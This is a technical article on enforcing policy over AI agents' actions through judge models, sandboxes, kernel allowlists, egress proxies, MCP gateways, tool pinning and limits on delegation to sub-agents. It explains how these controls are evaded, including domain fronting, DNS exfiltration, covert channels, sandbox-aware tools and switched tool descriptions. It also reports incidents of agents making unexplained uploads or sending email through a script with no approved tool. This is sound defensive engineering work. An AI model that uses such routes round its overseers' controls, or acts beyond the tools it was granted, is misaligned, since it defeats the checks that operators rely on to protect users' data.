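| What the judge receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
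| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With only the text, the judge treated everything as suspicious and blocked most of the harmless tools. For the second row, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted what would happen. These predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation did, but the judge still blocked most of the safe twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the model couldn't read. The judge could approve the harmless tools with confidence only with observation.

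A judge that received the observed effects and the command, but not the user's request, did best, with 1.0% harm and no safe twins blocked. This probably wouldn't carry over to other tasks. In YoloFS-Ext, the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention, so it can be detected from the file changes alone. In other tasks, the user may have asked for a folder to be deleted.

It also matters when the decision is made and who makes it. One of the six existing systems, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and three of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes an earlier design that takes a snapshot and restores it automatically, but only if the command ends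 with an error, so it would not undo the changes if a tool overwrote the wrong file and finished normally.

Rules can also replace the judge model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, translates its system calls into a few basic actions such as "copy" and "upload", and applies fixed rules to those actions. Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two benchmarks, with false-block rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. Some of the false blocks come from deliberate caution. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed from the first to the second. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access and are wrong only because of what they mean, since a rule can establish that a command will delete `src/` but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

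### What a trial run cannot undo

Restoring the snapshot reverses only what happened inside the container. If a command has sent a message, changed a remote database or published code, the effect has already happened by the time the judge decides. CAPER therefore has to disable the network during the trial run. A command that needs the network then fails, unless the operator lets it download from approved sources or sets up a stand-in server that records the request and returns a placeholder reply. *Cordon* (2026) describes the same trade-off across agent defenses, in which early checks can prevent damage, while later ones have more behavior to inspect but may come too late for irreversible effects.

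For the refund agent, this means nobody can try `send_money` and then roll it back. This is less of a problem for payments, because ordinary rules about arguments handle them well. Shell commands that act on the outside world, such as one that publishes a software package, are harder because their text reveals little about their effects and running them is irreversible.

A trial run also shows only what the program did that time. An attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no damage there, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues list both possibilities, and neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER.

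### Narrower tools

An operator can avoid much of the problem by not offering a shell. The refund agent, for example, doesn't need `run_shell`. If it needs payment records, a tool that takes a customer number and a date is easier to constrain than one that takes a database query. A developer writes the tool's code in advance and others can review it, so the model supplies only the values.

Anthropic similarly warns that a rule limiting the download program `curl` to one website by matching its arguments is fragile, because the same address can be written in several forms and a server can redirect the request. It suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing Claude Code's own fetching tool for chosen domains. It adds that this isn't enough by itself, since an agent with a shell can still reach the network in other ways.

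A narrow tool helps only if the code it runs is fixed in advance. A tool called `clean_build` that ran `make clean` would still delete the source code in the second workspace. The tool would have to delete the `build/` folder directly, without reading the Makefile. Coding agents also can't give up general commands entirely, because running unfamiliar programs is a large part of their work.

### Limits that every child process inherits

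An operating-system sandbox restricts what the running program can do instead of checking the command's text. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation. The restrictions apply to the command and every process it starts, so they cover a deletion whether it comes from the command itself, a script or a compiled tool.

The sandbox's boundary is coarse, however. As of May 2026, sandboxed commands could by default write only in the project folder but could read almost the whole computer. The harmful version of `make clean` deletes `src/`, which is inside the project folder, so the sandbox would allow it. The sandbox also applies only to shell commands, while the permission rules still govern Claude Code's built-in file tools. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it, though an administrator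 could make it refuse instead.

Matching text matters again when a command has to leave the sandbox. In Codex, rules about command text decide which commands may run outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets its engineers' agents run common harmless commands there without approval. A rule that is too broad therefore exempts unintended commands from both the approval step and the sandbox.

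Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose joining the two kinds of check, so that the decision about a tool call sets the limits for the processes it starts. Each tool comes with a manifest, a list of the files, network addresses and other resources it needs. When the agent proposes a call, AgentKernel first checks it against the manifest and the agent's own permissions, and can pass ambiguous cases to a judge model. The permissions that remain are those on which every party agrees:

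S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the developer declared, S_ops is what the operator granted, and S_ctx is what the present context allows. A privileged program turns the result into an allowlist of paths and addresses. Before the tool starts, it installs the allowlist in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs there. All child processes inherit the allowlist, and AgentKernel pauses any process that violates it.

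Zou and colleagues argue that neither check is enough on its own. A check on the call can't follow what the tool's code does later, and a check on system calls can't distinguish a file write the user wanted from an identical one that an attacker prompted. In the `make clean` example, the first check could establish that the call is for cleaning and needs to delete files only in `build/`. The kernel would then stop the Makefile from touching `src/`.

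But someone has to know beforehand that cleaning needs only `build/`. A dedicated cleaning tool's manifest can list just that directory, whereas a general shell's has to list almost everything. The approach therefore works best with narrow tools, and checking commands after the fact, as CAPER does, remains useful when nobody can list their needs in advance. AgentKernel also depends on the agent having no other route to its tools, and its kernel checks work fully only on Linux. Zou and colleagues present an architecture and leave formal proofs to later work.

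ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, also uses eBPF to enforce an agent's rules in the kernel, covering every process the agent starts. They built a benchmark from the instruction files of 64 software projects, which contain rules such as "run the full test suite before committing". ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, one of which matched patterns in tool calls. Another enforced rules in the kernel but didn't tell the agent why it had refused an action, so some of ActPlane's advantage probably comes from its explanations. ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a more demanding task, compiling an operating-system kernel, by up to 8.4%.

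Even when the kernel enforces it, a rule that names a program matches only programs with that name. ActPlane can stop every process that runs `git`, but the rule doesn't match a different program that does the same job. The kernel can still check that program's file writes and network connections.

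## Checking outbound requests

A rule can limit the refund agent's `fetch_url` tool to the payment provider's website, but `run_shell` can start a program that opens its own connection to any server. In *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, Imam (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent in Microsoft's Foundry service that needs two web services, one for vendor details and one for payment records. Imam argues that a tool list does not limit where the agent can connect, because a document might contain an unfamiliar upload link or a software library might follow an unexpected URL.

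An agent's harness can also send data. Roy and Narang (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, report on Grok Build, a coding agent whose traffic an independent researcher intercepted. While the agent worked on its task, its harness was uploading the whole project to Google Cloud Storage. In a test with a 12 GB project, about 5.1 GiB had left the machine by the time the recording ended. The upload included files that the researcher had told the agent not to read, because that instruction reached only the model and the harness did the uploading. A check on tool calls could not have caught the uploads, since they didn't involve any. They stopped in July 2026 after a change on the company's servers.

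Sometimes a model proposes an outbound connection for no known reason. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* recounts a test by the AI company Cohere, which asked Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting suspicious downloads. During the task, the model tried to upload a test string to a storage area in Alibaba's cloud. Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and couldn't establish whether someone had designed the behavior or it was left over from training. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, and it would have failed whatever the cause.

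These cases require an enforcement point on the network, outside the agent's process. In a common design, an operating-system sandbox blocks all direct internet access and allows only a connection to a proxy, a program that contacts other servers on the agent's behalf. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic, so a sandboxed command can send requests to it but can't change its rules.

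Direct routes to the network must be closed so that requests can't bypass the proxy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that Codex passes the proxy's address to every program it starts through environment variables, which are settings that a program can read. A program can also ignore them, so they can't force traffic through the proxy. InsiderLLM also found that a Linux service setting meant to cut off a program's network access let everything through, without an error, under an ordinary user account. Imam recommends testing a call that should fail as well as one that should succeed.

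### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the refund agent runs a script that sends a refund order to `https://api.payments.example/v1/refunds`. The script needs the numeric address for `api.payments.example`, so it first queries the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. A company can run its own DNS server that answers only for listed names, but this doesn't stop a program that already has the address.

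The DNS lookup can also leak data. A program can put data in the name it looks up, and DNS passes that name to a server that the domain's owner controls, even if no connection follows. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* warns about this in its rules for direct connections. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` authorizes lookups for every matching name, so NVIDIA recommends exact names.

The script next opens a connection to the address it received, on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A firewall can check the address and port, and can block connections to the company's internal network and to the addresses where cloud machines get their credentials. But large hosting companies serve many websites from the same address, so the firewall can't always determine which site the script is contacting.

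The address behind a name can also change. A permitted name might lead to a public server during the check and to an internal machine a moment later. To prevent this, the proxy has to look up the name itself, check the resulting address and connect to that same address. *Network policies* describes such a check in Docker's agent sandboxes, but the proxy skips it for speed if the administrator has explicitly allowed the host. NVIDIA's OpenShell similarly lets a host listed by its exact name lead to a private address, while a wildcard needs a separate list of permitted addresses. This is convenient for a company's internal services, which usually have private addresses, but it makes the security of both products depend on whoever controls the DNS entry of a listed host.

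With a proxy in place, the script asks the proxy to connect it to `api.payments.example`. The proxy can compare this name with its list, but everything after that is encrypted. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way, allowing or blocking requests by hostname without decrypting the traffic. But the program supplies the hostname, and it can name a different site inside the encrypted part. A hosting company that serves both sites may then deliver the request to the second one. *Claude Code Sandboxing* gives this technique, called domain fronting, as a reason why the built-in proxy can't fully prevent data theft.

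A proxy can close this gap by decrypting the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the administrator has told the sandbox to trust, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. It can then check that the script is making a POST request (the kind that submits data) to `/v1/refunds`, read the amount in the body, and search the body for secrets. OpenShell has a built-in filter that removes text matching a pattern, such as the format of an access key. Such a filter misses a key that the program has encoded or compressed.

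A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every password and message that passes through it, so an attacker who takes over the proxy can read them too. Some programs accept only the real server's certificate and won't work with a decrypting proxy. For these, Docker offers a bypass mode, in which the proxy checks the host and port and passes the traffic through without decrypting it.

| Where the check happens | Information available | What it can decide | What it misses |
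|---|---|---|---|
| URL in the tool call | the full address, before anything leaves | whether this tool may load it | later redirects, traffic from other programs |
| Name lookup | the requested name | whether to supply an address | programs that already have the address, data hidden in a permitted name |
| Address and port | two numbers | whether to allow a connection to this machine and service | which site a shared address will serve, later changes in name resolution |
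| Proxy without decryption | the hostname, the amount of data | whether to allow this host | method, path and body, a different hostname inside the encryption |
| Proxy with decryption | method, path, headers and body | whether to allow this particular request | disguised data, what the service does with the data later |

Redirects show why it matters where requests are checked. A permitted server can reply with an instruction to load a different address, and many web tools follow it automatically. A check on the argument of `fetch_url` covers only the first address, whereas a proxy receives the second as a new request and checks it separately. But some services, such as translation sites, load other pages on a visitor's behalf. The proxy then handles only the traffic to the permitted service, not the service's own requests for those pages.

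### Rules per program, method and path

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, supports most of these checks. Each block of its network rules lists destinations and the programs that may contact them. The proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the program both match the same block, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. Here is a block adapted from NVIDIA's example for GitHub, the code-hosting service:

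```yaml
read_bug_reports:
  endpoints:
    - host: api.github.com
      port: 443
      access: read-only
      enforcement: enforce
      protocol: rest
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/gh
    - path: /usr/bin/node
```

The `read-only` setting allows GET requests, which retrieve data, and two related methods. GitHub's command-line program `gh` can therefore read a bug report through this interface but can't submit one, because submitting requires a POST request. An administrator can replace the setting with a list of permitted methods and paths, or add deny rules, which take precedence as they do in Cedar.

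The last line weakens the limit on programs, because any script the agent writes for Node gets the same access. Such a script can still only read, and only from GitHub.

Without `protocol: rest`, the proxy passes the traffic through without reading it, so it can't limit methods or paths. With `enforcement: audit` instead of `enforce`, it logs forbidden requests but lets them through. OpenShell does refuse to load a policy if a block requests inspection but lists nothing as permitted, which is a likely mistake.

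Two NVIDIA pages contradict each other on wildcards in paths. *Customize Sandbox Policies* says `*` matches one segment between slashes, while the *Policy Schema Reference* allows it to match across slashes. NVIDIA's sample rule blocks POST requests to `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews` to stop an agent from reviewing code changes on GitHub. GitHub's real paths have two segments after `/repos/`, the owner and the project. If `*` matches only one segment, the rule never applies and the agent can submit reviews. An administrator could find out which behavior applies by sending a request that the rule should block.

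Operators can change OpenShell's network rules while the agent is working. The new rules apply to the next web request, but a raw data stream that is already open continues, so removing a host from the allowlist during an incident may not stop a transfer in progress. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which uses OpenShell, denies requests by default and asks an operator about each request to an unlisted destination, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*.

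### Audit modes and defaults

Microsoft attaches Foundry's outbound policy to the agent's definition, so a reviewer can read the permitted destinations without searching the agent's code. The feature was in preview in September 2026, and Microsoft advised against using it in production. In Imam's example, the policy allows the two services that the invoice agent needs and sets the default action to `Deny`, but its mode is `Audit`. The operator first observes which calls the agent makes and only later switches to `Enforced`. Until then, the `Deny` setting doesn't block anything. As with the logging mode of AWS's AgentCore, someone may forget to switch to enforcement.

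Even in enforced mode, the policy doesn't cover every connection, because Microsoft separately allows those that Foundry itself needs. According to Microsoft, a hosted agent's traffic also leaves by two routes. The agent's own requests go out directly from its virtual machine, while its calls to tool servers pass through a separate proxy. If a test request is blocked on one route, that doesn't show that the other route would block it too.

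Claude Code's sandbox was off by default as of October 2026, according to Anthropic. Once a user turns it on, Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the model instead lists the hosts along with the command, and a second model reviews both.

The list of permitted domains doesn't limit Claude Code's built-in web tools, or tool servers on the same computer, which run with the user's full access. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also propose running it again outside the sandbox. If the user has already allowed all `curl` commands, a `curl` retry needs no approval and doesn't pass through the proxy. Administrators can disable these retries. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. That would also cover uploads by the harness, such as Grok Build's.

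In Codex, the proxy starts only when a permission profile enables network access. According to Vaughan, the proxy can allow a connection, refuse and log it, or decrypt it for closer inspection.

As of March 2026, Docker's sandboxes allowed web traffic to any public site by default and blocked only private and other internal addresses. Docker also reverses the usual names for its settings. Its "allowlist mode" allows everything except listed destinations, and its "denylist mode" blocks everything except listed destinations, so an administrator who wants default deny and chooses by name will get default allow.

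### When a permitted host accepts anyone's data

A default-deny policy that checks only hostnames can still let an attacker steal data. Suppose the refund agent's company keeps receipts in Google Cloud Storage and permits `storage.googleapis.com`. Anyone can rent storage there, including an attacker, and requests to the attacker's storage can use the same hostname. A rule that permits this hostname therefore allows the agent to send receipts to the company's storage and the customer file to the attacker's. The rule might also have allowed Grok Build's background uploads, which went to the same service.

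Docker warns that allowing `github.com` gives an agent access to everything on the site, including other users' content, and that agents could use it to send data out. Yet Docker's own example of "strict control", a policy for installing software packages, includes `github.com`. This is understandable, since many packages come from there and coding agents often need a site where anyone can publish.

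The company can narrow the gap by permitting only destinations it owns. If receipts go to its own server, an attacker gains nothing by having the agent upload data there unless the attacker can also read that server. Some storage services give each customer's storage area its own hostname. The policy can then permit the company's exact hostname rather than a wildcard, which would admit every customer's area. If the storage area's name is in the URL path instead, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check it.

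The company can also control which account the agent uses. OpenShell can give programs in the sandbox a placeholder instead of a real access key. The proxy substitutes the real key only if the request's host, port and path match the destination the administrator set for that key, and otherwise refuses the request. An attacker who obtains the placeholder can't use it elsewhere, but the agent could still upload the customer file to a permitted host with a key that the attacker supplied.

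OpenShell also has an option that addresses this for AWS services. The proxy removes any authorization the program attached and signs the request with the company's own credentials. The upload then runs under the company's account, which the company can restrict to its own storage, and AWS enforces that restriction.

Limiting which HTTP methods an agent can use reduces how much data can leave. If the agent only needs to download packages, a rule that allows GET and refuses POST blocks most ordinary uploads. But a request's method doesn't always show whether it reads or changes data. Git, the version-control program, downloads a project with a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, so a read-only rule based on methods would block the download. With GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, reads and changes can both go to the same path by POST. OpenShell therefore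 has a separate GraphQL mode that reads the request body to distinguish queries from changes.

Even a GET request sends data, because the server receives the text of the address. InsiderLLM describes a run in which a model invented 11 addresses and its page-loading tool requested all of them. One contained a fragment of the file the agent was working on. The fragment was harmless, but an attacker can instruct a model to put private data in an address and load it.

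Anthropic's web-fetching tool doesn't load addresses that the model composed, only those that appeared in the user's messages or in earlier tool results. Willison (2025) considers this rule the tool's strongest protection against common forms of data theft, but also points out that applications often put untrusted text into user messages, so an attacker may be able to supply an address. Even then, the model can't add private data to it. A proxy can't enforce this rule because it has no record of where an address came from. Keeping that record would require provenance labels, which mark the origin of a piece of data and stay with it as the agent uses it.

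Most agents also have to send data to at least one outside company. Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, the harness sends the model provider the whole prompt, including any private files the agent has read. Docker reminds administrators that a strict policy will block the model's service unless they list it. OpenShell handles this traffic separately, through a local address with its own configuration, so the ordinary rules don't need to list the provider. Roy and Narang note that a network policy can restrict where data goes but can't prove how the recipient handles it.

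### The confinement problem

Data can still leak even if a company permits only the destinations and methods that the agent needs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) explains why. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might do so through three kinds of channel, including storage channels and legitimate channels. A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel has a proper purpose that the program abuses. For example, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill for the service, and the program can encode data in the amount.

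The remaining kind, the covert channel, was never meant to carry information. For example, a program can signal to another on the same computer by switching between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while the second program measures how fast its own work runs. The signal is noisy, but suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect isn't zero. An agent could similarly send information through its network traffic, for example by varying the timing of permitted requests.

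Lampson describes a rule that would be sufficient, total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. He considers it impractical, and for an agent it would rule out web searches, package downloads and payments. It can still make sense for some work. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

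A less drastic rule is that when a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. A sandbox does this for programs an agent starts on the same machine, because they inherit the sandbox's limits. It can't confine an outside server, which runs on a machine someone else controls.

Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels is masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into them. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from published prices, so the program can no longer choose it. If the refund agent may refund any amount below $500, it can choose among about 50,000 values in whole cents, and one refund can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of information to its recipient. The refund tool could mask this channel by taking the amount from the original charge, so that the agent couldn't use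 the amount to send information.

Masking every channel can be expensive. Lampson's cheaper alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Suppose an agent may load any of *N* pages on a permitted website, at most *r* times an hour, and an attacker can read the website's access log. Leaving timing aside, the agent's choice of pages can reveal at most

*R* = *r* · log₂ *N* bits per hour.

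With 1,000 pages and 60 requests an hour, *R* is about 600 bits an hour. At that rate, a 1 GB customer file would take about 1,500 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 minutes. A rate limit therefore protects a large database well but does almost nothing to protect a key. It is safer to keep keys out of the sandbox and let the proxy insert them.

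## Checking messages to tool servers and other agents

If the payment provider offers its services to agents through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, lookups and payments are both POST requests to the same path, as with GraphQL. The engine therefore needs rules about the contents of the messages.

An MCP client is part of the agent's harness. It connects to servers, which may be remote or may run on the user's own computer, and fetches a list of tools from each. The current version of the protocol dates from July 28, 2026. It has no sessions, so each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it, according to the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). Here is the $80 refund in this format, shortened:

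```http
Mcp-Name: send_money
Mcp-Method: tools/call

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_money",
            "arguments": {"to_account": "adler-4417", "amount": 80.00}}}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool name so that a gateway can authorize the request without parsing the body. But a script that the agent wrote could put `list_transactions` in the header and `send_money` in the body. The protocol's list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes an error code for mismatched headers, but it is safer for the gateway to compare the header and body itself than to rely on the server. The gateway has to read the body anyway to check the amount, because a tool definition can have some arguments copied into headers, but not decimal numbers.

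### What a tool list leaves out

MCP servers can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. A resource is a piece of data with an address, such as a customer file, and the client fetches it with `resources/read`. A prompt is ready-made text for the model, which the client fetches with `prompts/get`. Suppose an administrator forbids the tool `export_customers`, but the server also offers the customer file as a resource. The rule doesn't apply to `resources/read`, so the agent can fetch the file unless the gateway blocks messages that its rules don't mention.

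A server can also respond to a tool call, resource read or prompt request by asking the client for more input, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). This can be information from the user (elicitation), text from the client's model (sampling) or a list of the folders the server may work in (roots). The client collects the input and resends the original request with it attached.

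A rule that tests only a call's name and arguments can easily miss data added when the call is repeated. Suppose the refund agent calls `list_transactions` and the server requests the customer's tax number. If the user supplies it, the client repeats the call with the same name and arguments and puts the tax number in a separate field, `inputResponses`. The rule gives the same result both times, although the second call sends private data. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, once a developer has registered a function to handle such requests, the official Ruby client fulfills them and repeats the call automatically.

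A client can refuse these requests in advance by not declaring the capabilities they need. Every message to the server lists the client's capabilities, and the server must not request any others. A hostile server might do so anyway, so the client also has to ignore requests for undeclared capabilities. The July revision deprecated sampling and roots, so new agents lose little by declaring neither. Elicitation is more useful. Supabase, a database company, wants to use it to ask users for confirmation before a query deletes data.

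Default deny at this level means that the engine has a list of permitted methods and refuses every other message. A rule set for the refund agent might look like this:

| Message | What the server receives | What comes back | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tools/list` | a request for the list | tool descriptions, which the model reads | allow, then compare with the approved definitions |
| `tools/call` | tool name and arguments | a result, or a request for input | allow approved tools, check the arguments |
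| `resources/read` | the resource's address | the resource's content | allow only the company's refund policy |
| `prompts/get` | prompt name and arguments | text for the model | refuse |
| Answer to elicitation | information from the user | the result of the repeated call | ask the user each time |
| Answer to sampling or roots | text from the client's model, or folder names | the result of the repeated call | refuse |
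| Anything else | unknown | unknown | refuse |

The last row is needed because methods change, just as tools do. The July revision replaced `resources/subscribe` with `subscriptions/listen`, and a redesigned extension for long-running tasks added `tasks/update`, which sends input to the server. The rule set above blocks both new methods until someone reviews them.

### Pinning the server and the tool

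A rule for `tools/call` has to specify more than a tool name. It should also fix a server *s*, an approved tool definition *d* and a credential *k*. The engine then permits a call *c* only if

server(*c*) = *s* ∧ H(definition(*c*)) = H(*d*) ∧ credential(*c*) = *k*

and the arguments meet the rule's conditions. Here H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does.

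Tool names are unique only within one server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so if two servers each offer a tool called `search`, a rule that permits `search` covers both. Adding the name that a server reports for itself doesn't solve this, because another server can report the same name. A rule should therefore identify the server by the address that the administrator entered or, for a server on the user's computer, by the exact program. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes systems that looked up tool names automatically in public registries or local modules, where attackers used matching names to get their own code loaded.

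The definition matters because a server can change it after approval. In a demonstration that the NSA recounts, researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp, the messaging service, and to a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages, which came from the trusted server. A client can prevent such a switch by pinning the definition:

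1. When an administrator approves a tool, the client puts the full definition into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, and stores its hash with the server's address.
2. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it hashes every definition again.
3. If a hash has changed or a tool is new, the client hides the tool from the model, refuses calls to it and shows the administrator the difference.

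Hiding the changed tool is essential because its description can influence the model as soon as the model reads it, even if the agent never calls the tool. The drawback of pinning is that correcting a spelling mistake also blocks the tool until someone approves the new text.

A tool's behavior can change while its hash still matches, because the hash covers the tool's definition and not its code. For a server on the user's computer, an administrator can pin the server's program as well. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time without changing the definition.

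### A server's description of its own tools

A tool definition can include annotations about risk, such as that the tool is read-only or that its changes aren't destructive. The project's post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls them hints and gives deliberately cautious defaults. Without annotations, a client should assume that a tool makes changes, that the changes may be destructive, and that the tool interacts with the outside world.

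Many clients use the hints to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. But an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. If a client automatically approves every tool with that mark, the server's operator in effect writes the client's allow rules. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust.

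One option is to let a server's unverified hint about its own tool make the rules stricter but never looser. A client loses no protection by treating a tool as destructive when the server labels it that way. Before loosening the rules for a tool labeled read-only, the administrator needs other evidence, such as a credential limited to read access.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy explained why the choice of credential matters, using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system permitted the write and the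 output replaced the billing data.

The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission. The mistake was to use the compiler's authority to write to a file that the user had chosen. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could give only capabilities they held.

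An MCP gateway with a broad credential can become a confused deputy too. Suppose a company's gateway holds a credential that can refund any customer, but a worker in Leeds may refund only Leeds customers. A planted instruction leads her agent to propose a refund to an account in Boston. If the gateway checks only whether its own credential covers the refund, the payment goes through, and the provider can't tell that the worker had no right to request it. The gateway should check the call against the worker's rights. It can also use a separate token that is valid only for Leeds customers, so the provider refuses the payment even if the gateway's rule has a gap.

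GitHub's MCP server shows the risk of a broad credential. The NSA reports that users gave the server's tools blanket access, which could cover both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), an MCP server must reject a token that the sign-in service issued for a different server. It also must not forward the client's token to another service, for which it needs its own token. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives one reason: the next service might treat a forwarded token as already checked by the MCP server. That guide uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem with consent. A service may store a user's approval of an MCP server, and then skip the consent page when an attacker's client connects through the same server.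 The remedy is for the MCP server to ask for and record the user's consent separately for each client.

The removal of sessions from MCP creates another way to make this mistake. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished batch of refunds, gives the model an identifier to use in later calls. An attacker who learns the identifier could try to use it from another account. The MCP specification warns that for servers with sign-in, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", so the server has to check the caller's rights on every call.

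A gateway can't check a call that doesn't pass through it. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg retells a case in which an employee asked an agent to send an email, but the company had given the agent no email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Greenberg recommends listing every route to an action and enforcing the decision at the service where those routes meet, which in this case is the mail service.

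### Messages to other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent give work to another, possibly at a different company. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026. Each agent publishes an agent card that lists its address, its skills and how to sign in. A client sends a message and receives either a direct reply or a task that it can track until the work ends. The agents can cooperate without access to each other's memory or tools.

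This privacy makes messages hard to check. An A2A message has no field that names the requested operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. "Refund the duplicate charge" and "refund every charge since January" are both text in a `SendMessage` request. A policy engine can decide which agent may receive the message and with which credential, but it has no tool name or amount to test. The agent card lists skills, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and the request doesn't specify one.

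AGNTCY, a project that develops identity and access tools for agents, suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation and its target. The receiving agent would treat this declaration as untrusted and use it only to narrow what the sender may do, because otherwise a sender could gain authority by declaring it. The receiving agent would still check the work it performs and stop if that work exceeded the declaration. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

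Rules about A2A operations also need to cover options inside a message. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) shows that a client can ask the other agent to send task updates to a web address, using either a separate operation or a setting in `SendMessage`. If an engine blocks the separate operation but doesn't check the setting, an attacker can still have the results sent to an address of their choice. The client's network proxy can't block those updates, because the other agent's server sends them.

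The agent card needs checking too. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or put instructions for the client's model into the descriptions. A digital signature reveals changes to the card, but Ghumare notes that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization that signed it.

An A2A agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause the task and ask for authorization. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up, until the request reaches a person. Under A2A, the pause itself authorizes nothing, and agents must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages. But A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY proposes a signed permission that specifies the task, action, target and expiry time, but its software didn't issue one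 as of August 2026.

### Handing work to a sub-agent

Many harnesses let a main agent, the orchestrator, start sub-agents for parts of a task. Surapani and colleagues argue that in a sound system authority only shrinks as it passes from the user down to the tools. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to one agent and *R*ᵢ₊₁ is the set it requests for the next, the sub-agent should get

*A*ᵢ₊₁ = *A*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ₊₁.

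If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to find duplicate charges, that sub-agent needs only `list_transactions`. It cannot gain `run_shell` by requesting it, because the refund agent has no permission to use it. A sub-agent that works for two orchestrators should keep the permissions from each separate, since combining them could allow an action that neither orchestrator could take.

A harness can enforce a default-deny policy when one agent hands work to another. aioc's *Policies* describes a small open-source harness with separate rules for tool calls and handoffs. A handoff rule can check which agent is delegating, which agent will receive the work and what the instruction contains. If there is no handoff rule, the harness refuses the handoff.

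Limiting a sub-agent's tools doesn't ensure that its instruction matches what the user wanted. Suppose the user asks for one refund, but the orchestrator starts a sub-agent and tells it to refund every duplicate charge since January. All those refunds may be below $500 and go to real customers. In Claude Code, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message in the sub-agent's conversation. A check that reads only that conversation would treat every refund as authorized by the user.

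Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code uses a classifier, a model that judges proposed actions, to check both ends of a handoff to a sub-agent. One check runs before the sub-agent starts, when the classifier can still compare the instruction with the user's own words, and it can refuse the handoff. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's.

The other check takes place when the sub-agent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, because a prompt injection might have redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem, auto mode passes the results on with a security warning instead of discarding them. This preserves useful work if the classifier is wrong, but the protection depends on the orchestrator heeding the warning. The check also comes too late to stop a payment that the sub-agent has already made.

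### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

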